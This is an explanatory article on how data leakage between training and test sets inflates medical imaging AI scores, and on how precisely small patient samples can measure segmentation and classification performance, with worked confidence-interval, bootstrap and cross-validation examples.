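An image-level split pools the images of all patients and divides them at random. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) compared it with a patient-level split on scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. In one test, they randomly assigned made-up diagnoses to 200 people. Scans can't predict such a label for a new person, so a test without leakage should give about 50% accuracy.

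| Task | People | Accuracy, patient-level split | Accuracy, image-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up diagnoses | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's disease, smaller samples of the same people | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's disease, public collection | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's disease, one hospital | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |

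The ranges cover three two-dimensional networks. When the diagnoses were made up, the networks had no disease to learn, so they must have scored 94–96% by recognising whose brain each slice showed. This is easy because neighbouring slices are so alike, which also keeps the effective sample size low. For Parkinson's disease, networks that did no better than guessing on new people appeared more than 90% accurate when the same people were in the training and test data.

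Cutting the Alzheimer's sample from 200 people to 34 lowered the score when the data were split by patient but slightly raised it when they were split by image. A team that split by image could therefore wrongly conclude that 34 people are enough.

An image-level split makes it almost certain that the same patients appear in training and test data. Suppose every patient has 13 slices and a random fifth of all slices go into the test set. The chance that a given test slice has no other slice from the same patient in the training set is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. Even with only two images per patient, a test image has an 80% chance that the patient's other image is in the training set.

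### Forty people and early Parkinson's disease

*Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (Rahman, 2026) used functional MRI scans, which record brain activity over time, from 20 people with very early signs of Parkinson's disease and 20 healthy people. Slicing the scans at every time point produced several thousand images. With an image-level split, where images from the same person could be in both training and test data, all the networks reached about 99% accuracy or more.

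Rahman then split the people at random, with 32 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing, and accuracy fell to between 58% and 67%. The paper's summary gives a range of 60% to 81% for patient-level splits, but the 81% comes from repeating the random split and picking the one with the highest test accuracy. Rahman presents it as a best case, though selecting a result on test data is still another kind of leakage. Over repeated splits, the best network's accuracy averaged in the mid-60s.

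That network, MobileNet, was also the smallest, and Rahman concludes that small networks generalise better when patients are scarce. This may be true, but four test people are too few to show it. The choice of people affected the scores more than the choice of network did. The networks' test scores differed by at most 9 points, while each network scored 14 to 19 points lower on the four test people than on the four validation people.

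### Outlines leak too

A diagnosis is the same on every slice of a patient, and an outline changes only slowly from slice to slice. Software that tracked liver tumours from outlines on 5% of the slices could fill in most of the remaining outlines, so a network trained on slices 40 and 42 has been trained on nearly the right outline for slice 41.

Ivchenko (2026), in *CTSCAN*, measured the effect on 89 chest CT cases, using a network that outlined two kinds of lung damage and fluid around the lungs. The Dice score was 0.67 when the data was split by image, which put all 89 cases in both the training and test sets, and 0.21 when it was split by patient. Changing the loss or the sampling of slices moved the score by less than 0.03 under either split, so the choice of split mattered far more than the usual tuning. The size of the drop is uncertain because the patient-level test had only ten cases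 and 78 of the 89 cases came from one collection.

In *DWFAU-Net*, Memon, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) outlined the coronary arteries of 16 patients. Their network scored 0.870 with an image-level split and 0.691 on three patients it had never seen, though part of the gap arises because the two tests used different cut-offs for counting a voxel as artery. The validation score closely followed the training score under the image-level split, which developers normally take as a sign that the network isn't memorising, but a clear gap opened between them under the patient-level split.

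The effect was smaller for segmenting lung damage from COVID-19. *Comparing Different Data Partitioning Strategies for Segmenting Areas Affected by COVID-19* reports a 95% confidence interval for the Dice score of 0.67 to 0.79 when whole scans stayed together, and 0.82 to 0.87 when slices from the same scan could be in both training and test data. The share of correctly labelled pixels was above 99% either way because most of a scan is background, so the leak may not show up in that score at all.

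In dose prediction, the same patient can also end up in both training and test data when each patient has several plans, as in the brachytherapy and automatic-planning datasets described earlier. All of a patient's plans should therefore be in the same set.

### Repeat visits, second eyes and altered copies

Processing whole volumes keeps neighbouring slices from being split between training and test data, but scans of the same person can still be split, because people often have more than one. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, trained a 3D network to classify MRI scans as healthy, mildly impaired or Alzheimer's disease, using scans from 111 people, many with several visits. Rumala divided the scans in three ways, ran five-fold cross-validation for each, and tested all the networks on 26 new people.

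| Way of dividing the scans | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on 26 new people |
|---|---|---|
| By person | 67% | 42% |
| By visit, so one person can be on both sides | 97% | 39% |
| After augmentation, so altered copies of one scan can be on both sides | 81% | 40% |

Guessing would give 33%. The three data splits produced equally poor networks, and only the estimates of their quality differed. Even the patient-level split gave an estimate 25 points too high, so separating patients doesn't guarantee that a score will hold for a new group of people.

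Testing on later scans can still put the same patient in both training and test data. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) points out that this happens when a person is scanned in both periods, and compares the anatomy in a 3D scan to a biometric signature.

The effect can also be small. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, studied photographs of both eyes of 3,332 patients. Allowing a patient's left eye to be in the training set and the right eye in the test set raised the score by 1.2 points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

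### Brain tumours: 3,064 slices from 233 patients

Patient-level and image-level splits differ in patient overlap, but their test sets usually also differ in size and mix of disease. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, removed those two differences. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour. A search found no identical images.

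They started from five folds that kept each patient's slices together, then built five image-level folds with the same number of slices of each tumour type. In the image-level folds, 224 of the 233 patients appeared in more than one fold. They trained four networks under both arrangements, and each network classified every slice once per arrangement. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the three tumour types.

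| Network | Patient-level folds | Image-level folds | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.043 (0.024 to 0.067) |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.046 (0.028 to 0.069) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 0.042 (0.024 to 0.063) |
| DenseNet121 | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.032 (0.014 to 0.053) |

Image-level folds raised scores by three to five points, which cut each network's measured error rate by more than half. For ResNet50, the error rate fell from 6.1% to 1.8%. The difference in scores stayed between 3.1 and 4.7 points when Li and Oluwadare retrained ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with new data splits and new random starting points.

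Splitting the folds by image also made the networks' confidence look more reliable. A well-calibrated network correctly classifies about 90% of the slices to which it assigns 90% confidence. ResNet50's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.032 when training and test patients were separate and 0.003 when they were mixed. A hospital relying on the second figure would trust the network's confidence too much on new patients.

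Li and Oluwadare then tested whether the networks were recognising patients. They kept the test slices fixed and changed only part of the training set. One version included other slices from the test patients. The control replaced these with the same number of slices of the same tumour type from other people. Recognising patients should help only in the first version.

When all eligible test patients were also represented in the training data, ResNet50 scored 0.059 and 0.002 higher in the two folds tested, and DenseNet121 scored 0.045 and 0.019 higher. Only the 0.059 difference remained significant after correction for the five planned tests, and the advantage didn't grow steadily as more test patients were represented.

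Scores changed in the same direction in every comparison, so training on slices from the same patient probably does raise them. We can't tell why from this experiment, because those slices share the patient's anatomy, the tumour's shape and position, and the scanner's settings. When Li and Oluwadare hid the tumour, balanced accuracy was still 0.80 to 0.93, but it was 0.36 to 0.48 on images showing only the tumour, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. This suggests that the networks relied heavily on the tumour's surroundings, although they had never trained on masked images, and the masking itself may have lowered their accuracy.

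The exact cue a network uses to identify a patient usually doesn't matter, because a new patient has a different skull and tumour. Scanner traits are an exception, because the next patient at the same hospital may well share them.

### Copies in a public test set

Many studies use the same slices in another form. A popular collection on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, merges them with images from two other sources and leaves out the patient identifiers. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) recovered some identifiers by matching the images to the originals. They traced 201 of the 1,600 official test images, and 192 of these (95.5%) came from patients who were also in the training set. This percentage may not hold for the other 1,399.

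Vangala and colleagues also found that 460 test images had a near-identical twin in the training set. Removing the twins barely changed the scores of nine networks, which rose by 0.009 on average. They conclude that a stable score doesn't prove that a test set is sound, and that the networks probably weren't memorising single images.

Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, offer a better explanation for the stable scores. They also searched the second release of the collection for mirrored and rotated copies, and found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images had a copy in training. Of the 917 test images they traced to the original slices, 915 came from patients who were also in the training set. Vangala and colleagues used a split of the same size as this release. If it is the same one, at least 809 of the 1,140 test images left after their clean-up still had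 a copy in training.

Duong and colleagues had made a similar mistake. They first estimated the effect of leakage at under half a point by comparing leaked test images with clean ones. But the two groups came from different sources, so differences in difficulty also affected the comparison. Only 87 test images had no link to the training set, and 74 of these were tumours from a source that had supplied no training images of that tumour type. When they retrained the same models on the same images, with no patient in both training and test data, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points.

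The images without a tumour in this collection come mostly from a different source than the others, and a patient-level split does not remove that difference. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple classifier on file properties such as image dimensions and file size, not the picture itself, and it distinguished tumour from non-tumour images with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Two of the networks that used the pictures reached 0.965 and 0.967. Duong and colleagues got 93% accuracy from image dimensions and colour format alone, even with a patient-level split.

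### Why the inflation differs so much

In the studies above, score inflation ranged from one point to more than 50. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) help explain this range in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* because they trained one small network on several datasets. The images came from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to record very thin, closely spaced slices of tissue.

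| Dataset | People | Accuracy, patient-level split | Accuracy, image-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, cancer or healthy | 45 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Retina, three classes | 45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Retina, four classes (version 2) | 5,319 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Retina, four classes (version 3) | 5,319 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Leakage can inflate scores more when the task is harder. A network that already classifies 94% of new patients' breast images correctly can gain at most six points from leakage, while one at 60% can gain up to 40. This is why the Parkinson's studies, where networks did little better than guessing on new people, show the largest inflation.

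The number of people also matters, because a network can memorise 34 brains more easily than 200. In the Alzheimer's experiment, the gap between the two splits was 41 to 45 points with 34 people and 28 to 31 points with 200. A few dozen patients with hundreds of slices each are therefore close to the worst case.

The effect also depends on how similar a patient's training and test images are. Neighbouring OCT slices are almost identical, whereas a person's two eyes have different patterns of blood vessels. In the official test set for version 2 of the larger retina dataset, 92% of the images came from people in the training set. Tampu and colleagues found that some test images closely resembled training images. Their network scored 0.91 on this test set, compared with 0.67 when the training and test patients were separate. The score was 0.70 on the official test set for version 3, which had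 no patient overlap with the training set.

The reported effects vary partly because studies measure them differently. Studies that retrain the network on splits with and without patient overlap find larger effects than those that only remove suspicious test images and rescore an existing network. A one-point change also means different things for Dice, accuracy and balanced accuracy.

### Checking a paper for leakage

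Most of the evidence a reader needs is in the description of the data:

1. Look for the number of patients in each set. If a paper gives only image counts, or its authors "randomly divided the images", assume that patients overlap until something shows otherwise.
2. Check that everything from one person stayed together, including repeat visits, paired organs, multiple treatment plans and augmented copies. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends checking at the level of the patient, visit, image, segment, site and time.
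3. Find out which decisions used the test patients. Choosing when to stop training, where to set a cut-off or which of several splits to report all count. So does calculating brightness statistics or selecting input features on the whole dataset before dividing it.
4. Be suspicious of near-perfect scores for a subtle diagnosis, especially if very different networks all reach them. According to *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart MRI, papers that test on random images usually report above 95% accuracy, and those that test on separate patients 60% to 90%.
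5. Trace where public images came from, including those in an external test. Vangala and colleagues found 83% of one popular brain tumour collection inside another, so a network trained on the larger one and "externally" tested on the smaller would mostly meet its own training images.

A reader with the data and code can also repeat the experiment with fake diagnoses. Each person has to keep the same fake label in training and test, as in Yagis and colleagues' study. Tampu and colleagues kept the real labels in the test set, so remembering the fake ones could not raise a network's score, and their check was inconclusive even on the split with 92% overlap.

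*BrainFusionNet* reports 98.9% accuracy on a four-class Kaggle collection of brain MRI slices, merged from several public sources. To guard against leakage, the researchers kept the official split into training and test images and augmented the images only after the split. They acknowledge that the collection has no patient identifiers, and they ran five-fold cross-validation on the training images to compensate.

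The cross-validation doesn't remove the inflation, because it splits the same patients' slices at random five times instead of once. The small spread between folds, 0.17 points, shows only that the score is repeatable. Readers can't correct the score by subtracting a typical amount, because the inflation depends on the task, the number of people and the kind of overlap. To correct it, someone would have to work out which patient each slice came from and train the network again.

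## How precisely can a few dozen patients measure a model?

With 20 test patients, a network's average Dice score is typically uncertain by four or five points in either direction, and a success rate by nearly 20 points. This uncertainty remains even when no test data has leaked into training, because a different 20 patients would have given a different score. Researchers can calculate the uncertainty, but few report it.

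### The interval around an average

Suppose a network scores 80 Dice points on average over 20 test patients. The patients' scores have a standard deviation, s, of 10 points, so about two-thirds lie between 70 and 90. A hospital wants to know the true mean, the average over all the similar patients it will ever treat.

Each patient's score has a variance of s². The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has a variance of n × s². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The square root of this, s/√n, is the standard error, the typical distance between a test average and the true mean. Averages of many independent values roughly follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

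mean ± 1.96 × s / √n

For the 20 patients this is 80 ± 4.4, so the interval runs from 75.6 to 84.4, almost 9 points wide. If researchers repeated the test with many new groups of 20 patients and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of patients needed for an interval of width w:

n = (3.92 × s / w)²

With s = 10, an interval 2 points wide takes about 384 patients. Halving the width always takes four times as many. These are the widths, in Dice points, for different spreads between patients:

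| Test patients | s = 3 | s = 10 | s = 15 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 12.4 | 18.6 | 24.8 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 13.1 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Papers often report a result as "0.80 ± 0.10". The second number is usually the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between patients and doesn't shrink as the test set grows. Multiplying it by 1.96 and dividing by √n gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for the mean.

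The factor 1.96 is slightly too low for small test sets, because researchers must estimate s from the same few patients. Student's t distribution corrects for this by raising the factor to 2.09 for 20 patients and 2.26 for 10. The 20-patient interval above then becomes 9.4 points wide.

The same calculation works for dose errors. The DoseBridge network had a mean error of −0.08 percentage points in the share of the lung receiving at least 20 Gy. With 10 test patients and a standard deviation of 3.8 points, the interval runs from about −2.8 to 2.6, so the network's true mean error could be more than two points in either direction.

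### The bootstrap

The formula relies on the bell curve, which may fit badly if most patients score 90 and two score zero. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by using the test set as a stand-in for the whole population. For 20 test patients it works like this:

1. The software picks a patient at random from the 20, notes the score, puts the patient back and picks again, until it has 20 scores. Some patients come up two or three times, and about seven don't come up at all.
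2. It averages the 20 scores.
3. It repeats both steps thousands of times.
4. It sorts the averages and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

This needs no new training and no new scans, only the list of scores. It also works for a median or any other summary.

The software has to pick whole patients, with all their slices, because treating slices from the same patient as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose 20 patients have 100 slices each and the within-patient correlation is 0.5. By the formula for effective sample size, the 2,000 slices are equivalent to about 40 independent measurements. A confidence interval that treated all 2,000 as independent would be about seven times too narrow.

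A bootstrap can't make up for patients who are missing from the test set. If none of the 20 patients has an unusually small tumour, none of the thousands of repetitions will include one.

### How wide the intervals are in practice

El Jurdi and Colliot (2022), in *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?*, measured this precision for hippocampus segmentation. They trained a U-Net on 100 MRI scans, validated it on another 50 and tested it on a further 110. The mean Dice score was 80.7 points, with a standard deviation of 10.75. The formula and the bootstrap both gave a confidence interval for the mean 4.0 points wide.

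They then drew smaller test sets from the 110 patients, 100 times for each size. The interval was 8.7 points wide on average with 20 patients and 10.1 points with 10, but for 10 patients the formula gives 13.3 when it uses the spread of all 110. Most of the small draws probably missed the few patients with very poor outlines, so their scores varied less than those of the full group. An interval calculated from a very small test set therefore tends to understate how imprecise the result is.

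El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, repeated the work with nnU-Net on an easy task and a harder one. These are the results of the 3D version:

| Target | Test patients | Mean Dice | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front part of the hippocampus | 110 | 89.7 | 2.8 | ± 0.5 |
| Swelling around a brain tumour | 334 | 80.3 | 11.9 | ± 1.3 |

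The tumour test had three times as many patients, but its interval was still more than twice as wide. El Jurdi and colleagues therefore don't recommend a single test size. They report that an interval one point wide requires 100 to 200 patients when the standard deviation is about 3, and more than 1,000 when it is about 15. Their formula gives nearly 3,500 for the second case. At that standard deviation, about 200 patients are enough for an interval four points wide. A team planning a study can take the likely standard deviation from earlier work on a similar target and use it to find the test size it needs.

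Distances in millimetres are harder to measure precisely than Dice scores. On the tumour scans, the width of the interval was 29% of the mean for the 95th percentile Hausdorff distance and 3% for the Dice score.

El Jurdi and colleagues looked at 133 papers on 3D segmentation that appeared in three leading journals in 2022. The median test set had 25 patients, and only 11 of the papers reported a confidence interval or a standard error.

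The largest study of the question so far, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), suggests that more patients are usually needed than in the worked example. It used the results of 19 networks on each of 12 segmentation tasks, including tumours of the liver, pancreas and colon. For a typical combination of network and task, an interval 10 Dice points wide required about 50 patients and one 5 points wide required about 250. This implies a standard deviation of nearly 20 points, twice the value in the worked example. For the easiest quarter of the combinations, fewer than 50 patients were enough for the 5-point interval.

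André and colleagues also checked whether the intervals were reliable. They fitted a smooth distribution to the real scores of each combination, which gave them a known true mean, and drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size from it. A 95% interval should contain the true mean in 95% of these sets. With 10 patients, the bootstrap intervals contained it in only 88 to 89% of sets, and the interval based on Student's t in 92.5%. From about 50 patients on, the choice of interval hardly mattered.

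Mean surface distances needed about 75 patients to be as reliable as Dice scores were with 25. A distance has no upper limit, so a few very inaccurate outlines can dominate the average. The intervals for Dice scores also failed worst when a few patients had extreme scores, since a small test set may leave out such patients or include too many of them.

One common variant of the bootstrap, BCa, failed badly for medians, and its intervals became less reliable as the test set grew. It is easy to use by mistake because it is the default in SciPy, a popular Python library. André and colleagues found that the simple version described above was the most dependable across settings.

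None of these intervals accounts for a change of hospital, which made the Norwegian network for the substantia nigra fail in Canada. The intervals also describe one finished network, so they don't show how much the score would change if the team trained again on other patients.

### Ten successes in eleven patients

Some results are yes or no for each patient, such as whether a network found any of the tumour. In the Wilms tumour study, the better networks did so in 10 of the 11 test children (91%).

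The formula for an average doesn't work here. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p is √(p × (1 − p)), which is 0.29 for p = 0.91. The formula then gives an interval from 74% to 108%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%.

The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, asks which true success rates are compatible with the result. If the true rate is p, the chance of at least 10 successes in 11 patients is

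11 × p¹⁰ × (1 − p) + p¹¹

The lower end of the interval, about 59%, is the success rate at which the chance of 10 or more successes in 11 patients falls to 2.5%. The upper end, about 99.8%, is the rate at which the chance of 10 or fewer successes, 1 − p¹¹, falls to 2.5%. The result is therefore consistent with a network that misses about two patients in five or one that almost never misses.

The exact interval is conservative. In simulations by André and colleagues, it contained the true value more than 95% of the time, while another method, the Wilson interval, came close to 95% even with 10 cases. For 10 successes in 11 patients, the Wilson interval runs from 62% to 98%. For 100 successes in 110 patients, the same success rate, it runs from 84% to 95%.

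Perfect results are uncertain too. If a clinician accepts all 20 outlines in a test, the exact interval for the acceptance rate runs from 83% to 100%. Clinicians accepted 14 of 15 treatment plans based on LaDose's predictions, and the interval for that rate starts at 68%.

Yes-or-no results need more patients than Dice scores because each patient contributes less information. A yes or no doesn't separate a nearly perfect outline from a mediocre one, as a Dice score does. André and colleagues found that a 5-point interval typically took about 1,000 cases for balanced accuracy, four times as many as for a mean Dice score. This is a reason to report the full scores, when available, alongside the count of failures.

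### Why cross-validation doesn't solve the problem

A team with 40 patients can hardly spare 20 for a test, so it often uses cross-validation. With five folds, the team trains five networks, each on 32 patients, and tests each network on the other 8, which gives 40 test scores.

The five folds aren't independent experiments. Any two of the networks share 24 of their 32 training patients, and the 8 patients who test one network help to train the other four. If the hospital's 40 patients happen to include very few small tumours, all five networks will have trained on too few, and none of the folds will properly test how well the networks handle them. The five scores therefore resemble each other more than scores from five new groups of patients would.

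Many papers nevertheless treat the standard deviation of the fold scores as a measure of precision. Dividing it by the square root of the number of folds is worse, as El Jurdi and Colliot point out, because researchers can choose any number of folds or repetitions. They could split the same 40 patients at random 1,000 times and get an extremely narrow interval without adding any patients. Calculating an interval from the 40 patients' own scores is better, but it still ignores the links between the networks, so its width is best read as a minimum.

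Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how far cross-validation can be from the truth. He simulated a simple diagnostic task with two groups of people, set up so that a classifier would be right about 75% of the time. He compared the accuracy from cross-validation with the same classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new cases. Combining the simulations with results from real brain scans, he gives these ranges, which cover about 90% of the errors:

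| People in the dataset | Typical error of the measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ± 15 points |
| 100 | ± 10 points |
| 300 | ± 6 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3 points |

Chance explains most of the error in measured accuracy. If a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% is tested once on each of 100 independent people, its measured accuracy will be within about 7 points of the true figure 90% of the time. The rest of the error comes from differences between trained classifiers and from cases that resemble each other. Ranges based on the standard error across folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

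The same uncertainty showed up in a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from MRI scans. The organisers scored every entry on 30 people and again on 28 others, and an entry's two scores commonly differed by up to about 15 points.

These figures are for yes-or-no diagnoses, so they would be too pessimistic for a mean Dice score. With 100 patients and a standard deviation of 10 Dice points, the formula gives an interval of about ± 2 points. But Varoquaux's reasons for distrusting the spread between folds also apply to segmentation and dose prediction.

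### How 61% can look like 95%

Flint, Cearns and colleagues showed the effect of small samples on the use of software to recognise depression in brain scans (*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, 2021). They used MRI scans of 934 people with depression and 934 healthy people. A simple classifier trained and tested on this full set was right 61% of the time.

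They then simulated the small studies common in the literature. For every sample size from 4 to 150, they drew 1,000 random samples with equal numbers of patients and healthy people. They ran leave-one-out cross-validation on each sample, training on everyone except one person, testing on that person and repeating this for each person. With 20 people, accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%. It was 70% or higher in 13% of the 20-person samples, but in only 2% of the 100-person samples.

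To find the cause, Flint and colleagues varied the training and test sets separately:

| Experiment | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the training set, always test on 300 | 32% to 69% | 51% to 70% |
| Train once on 1,254, vary the test set | 35% to 95% | 51% to 79% |

Small training sets sometimes produced poor classifiers, but testing them on a large set showed that they were poor. The very high scores came from small test sets. When tested on 20 people, the same well-trained classifier had a 30% chance of appearing at least 70% accurate.

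Chance alone can explain this. A model that is right 61% of the time will get at least 14 of 20 cases right in 28% of tests, and at least 19 of 20 in about one test in 1,400. Flint and colleagues drew 1,000 test sets of each size, so a score of 95% (19 of 20) was likely to turn up eventually.

Low scores are equally easy to get by chance, but researchers are less likely to publish them. Flint and colleagues note that many of the small studies reported accuracies of 80% or more, while 49 teams in a competition reached only 60 to 65% on a large independent test set. Varoquaux compared the studies in several reviews of brain imaging and also found that reported accuracy is generally lower in studies with more people. Luck and selective publication may not explain the whole decline, because larger studies may include more varied patients, which would make their task harder.

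In this experiment, training on more than 30 people brought no further gain, but we shouldn't assume the same for segmentation. Flint and colleagues think the classifier was learning a simple rule that it could pick up from a few people. Learning curves for segmenting tumours and small organs keep rising far past that number.

### Picking the best of ten models

A small validation set causes another problem when a team uses it to choose between models. Suppose the team trains ten equally good networks, tests them on 10 validation patients and keeps the one with the highest mean Dice score. With a standard deviation of 10 points between patients, each network's mean has a standard error of 10/√10, or 3.2 points. Some networks will score above their true mean and some below, and the team will keep the one with the largest upward error.

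The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score will therefore be too high by about 1.54 × 3.2, or almost 5 Dice points. The chosen network is only as good as the others, and it will probably score about 5 points lower on new patients.

Real networks tested on the same patients are not independent. A blurred scan or a tiny tumour lowers the score of every network, and an easy patient raises them all. This shared luck can make all ten scores too high or too low, but it doesn't help any of them to win. Only the part of the error that differs between networks contributes to the bias. If ρ is the correlation between two networks' scores across patients, the expected bias is

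bias = c × (s / √n) × √(1 − ρ)

where c depends on the number of networks. With a correlation of 0.8, the bias for ten networks falls from 4.9 to 2.2 points. The table gives the expected bias in Dice points for s = 10:

| Equally good models compared | 10 patients, ρ = 0 | 10 patients, ρ = 0.8 | 40 patients, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
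| 50 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

A team can easily reach 50 models without noticing, since five learning rates, five kinds of augmentation and two loss functions give 50 combinations. Saving the weights from the training step with the best validation score also selects among many versions of a model, though these are usually very similar.

Varoquaux demonstrated the effect on brain scans of one volunteer who had looked at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the labels in every other scanning session, so that no method could do better than 50% except by luck, and ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and preprocessing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The best combination reached 57% with 6 sessions and 71% with 4. A researcher who tried them all on four sessions and published only the best would have reported an accuracy of 71% that was due to luck.

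### Nested cross-validation

The simplest protection is a test set that nobody uses until the team has made all its choices. If there are too few patients for that, nested cross-validation puts one cross-validation inside another. With 40 patients and ten candidate settings, it could go like this:

1. The team sets aside 8 patients as the outer test fold.
2. It compares the ten settings by four-fold cross-validation on the other 32 and picks the best.
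3. It trains a new network with that setting on all 32.
4. It tests this network on the 8 patients, who had no influence on the choice.
5. It repeats the whole procedure for the other four groups of 8.

The winner of the inner comparison still has an inflated score, but the team discards it and reports only the outer scores. The team also has to redo any preprocessing that learns from the data, such as selecting input features, inside each outer round.

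Nested cross-validation requires many more training runs. The example takes 5 × (10 × 4 + 1) = 205, compared with 50 for an ordinary five-fold comparison of ten settings. If one 3D network takes a day to train, many groups can't run that many. They could instead fix the settings in advance, for example by using one default version of nnU-Net, so that there is no selection bias to remove.

The outer scores also measure the whole procedure, not one network. The five rounds may pick five different settings, and the final network, trained on all 40 patients, has no test score of its own. Nesting doesn't make the estimate more precise either, because the outer test still uses the same 40 patients in overlapping folds. Varoquaux and others used a nested design to check ordinary cross-validation on real brain scans, holding back half of the data as an independent comparison. They found that errors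 of 10 points in either direction were still common.

### How many patients stand behind cleared devices?

Some commercial AI devices have also been tested on small samples. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, and it publishes a summary of the evidence for most of them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023, three-quarters of them for radiology. Only 323 of the summaries gave a sample size. Among those, the median was 300, the middle half ran from 135 to 700, and the smallest sample had 5 participants.

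A test on 300 patients would give a solid estimate of a segmentation product's performance. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the mean Dice score would be 2.3 points wide. For a yes-or-no result with a 90% success rate, the interval would be about 7 points wide with 300 patients and about 10 points wide with 135. But the figures may not describe test patients alone, because Lin and colleagues call the number a "training sample size" in one part of the paper and a sample size in another. The devices that reported no number may also have been tested on fewer patients than those that did.

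Later surveys cover more devices but give less information about patient numbers. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 903 devices listed by August 2024, 505 had a reported clinical performance study, 218 were reported to have had none, and the other 180 had no information either way.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had a language model read 1,227 summaries published up to July 2025. It agreed with human readers on the number of hospitals and the timing of the tests for 82 to 97% of the devices they checked. The share of summaries that mention testing at more than one site rose over the years from 20% to more than 50%. The share with a prospective test, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the patients' data,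 stayed at about 10%.

Missing numbers don't prove that a test was small. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, a preprint, argues that critics of the FDA's process sometimes mistake a lack of public information for a lack of testing. The agency may have seen data that the summary leaves out, but patients and hospitals can judge only what is public. André and colleagues write that the FDA requires companies to report confidence intervals, although the document they cite appeared as draft guidance.

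Even a precise Dice score doesn't show that a device helps patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a census published in August 2026 by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, gives the count in its title. According to AuntMinnie's news report on the census, *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, experts recommend prospective studies of at least 500 patients before clearance and trials of 2,000 or more at several centres afterwards.

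With 500 patients, the interval around a 90% success rate is about 5 points wide. If one patient in ten belongs to a group that the network may handle worse, such as people with a single kidney, the test includes only 50 of them, and the interval for that group is about 17 points wide. A test on 25 patients would include two or three of them.

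## Can a small study show that one model is better than another?

A small study can show that one model is better if the difference is large. A test on 20 patients can usually detect a gain of about four Dice points, because testing both networks on the same patients cancels much of the uncertainty. But the typical gain in a published paper is one point, which can take hundreds of patients to confirm. Even then, the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs.

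### Comparing two networks on the same patients

Suppose networks A and B outline tumours in the same 20 patients. A paired comparison subtracts B's score from A's for each patient and analyses the 20 differences, so most of the luck that the two networks share drops out. The standard deviation of the differences is

s_d = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × ρ × s_A × s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two networks' scores and ρ is again the correlation between them. If both standard deviations are 10 points and ρ is 0.82, s_d is 6 points. With no correlation it would be 14.

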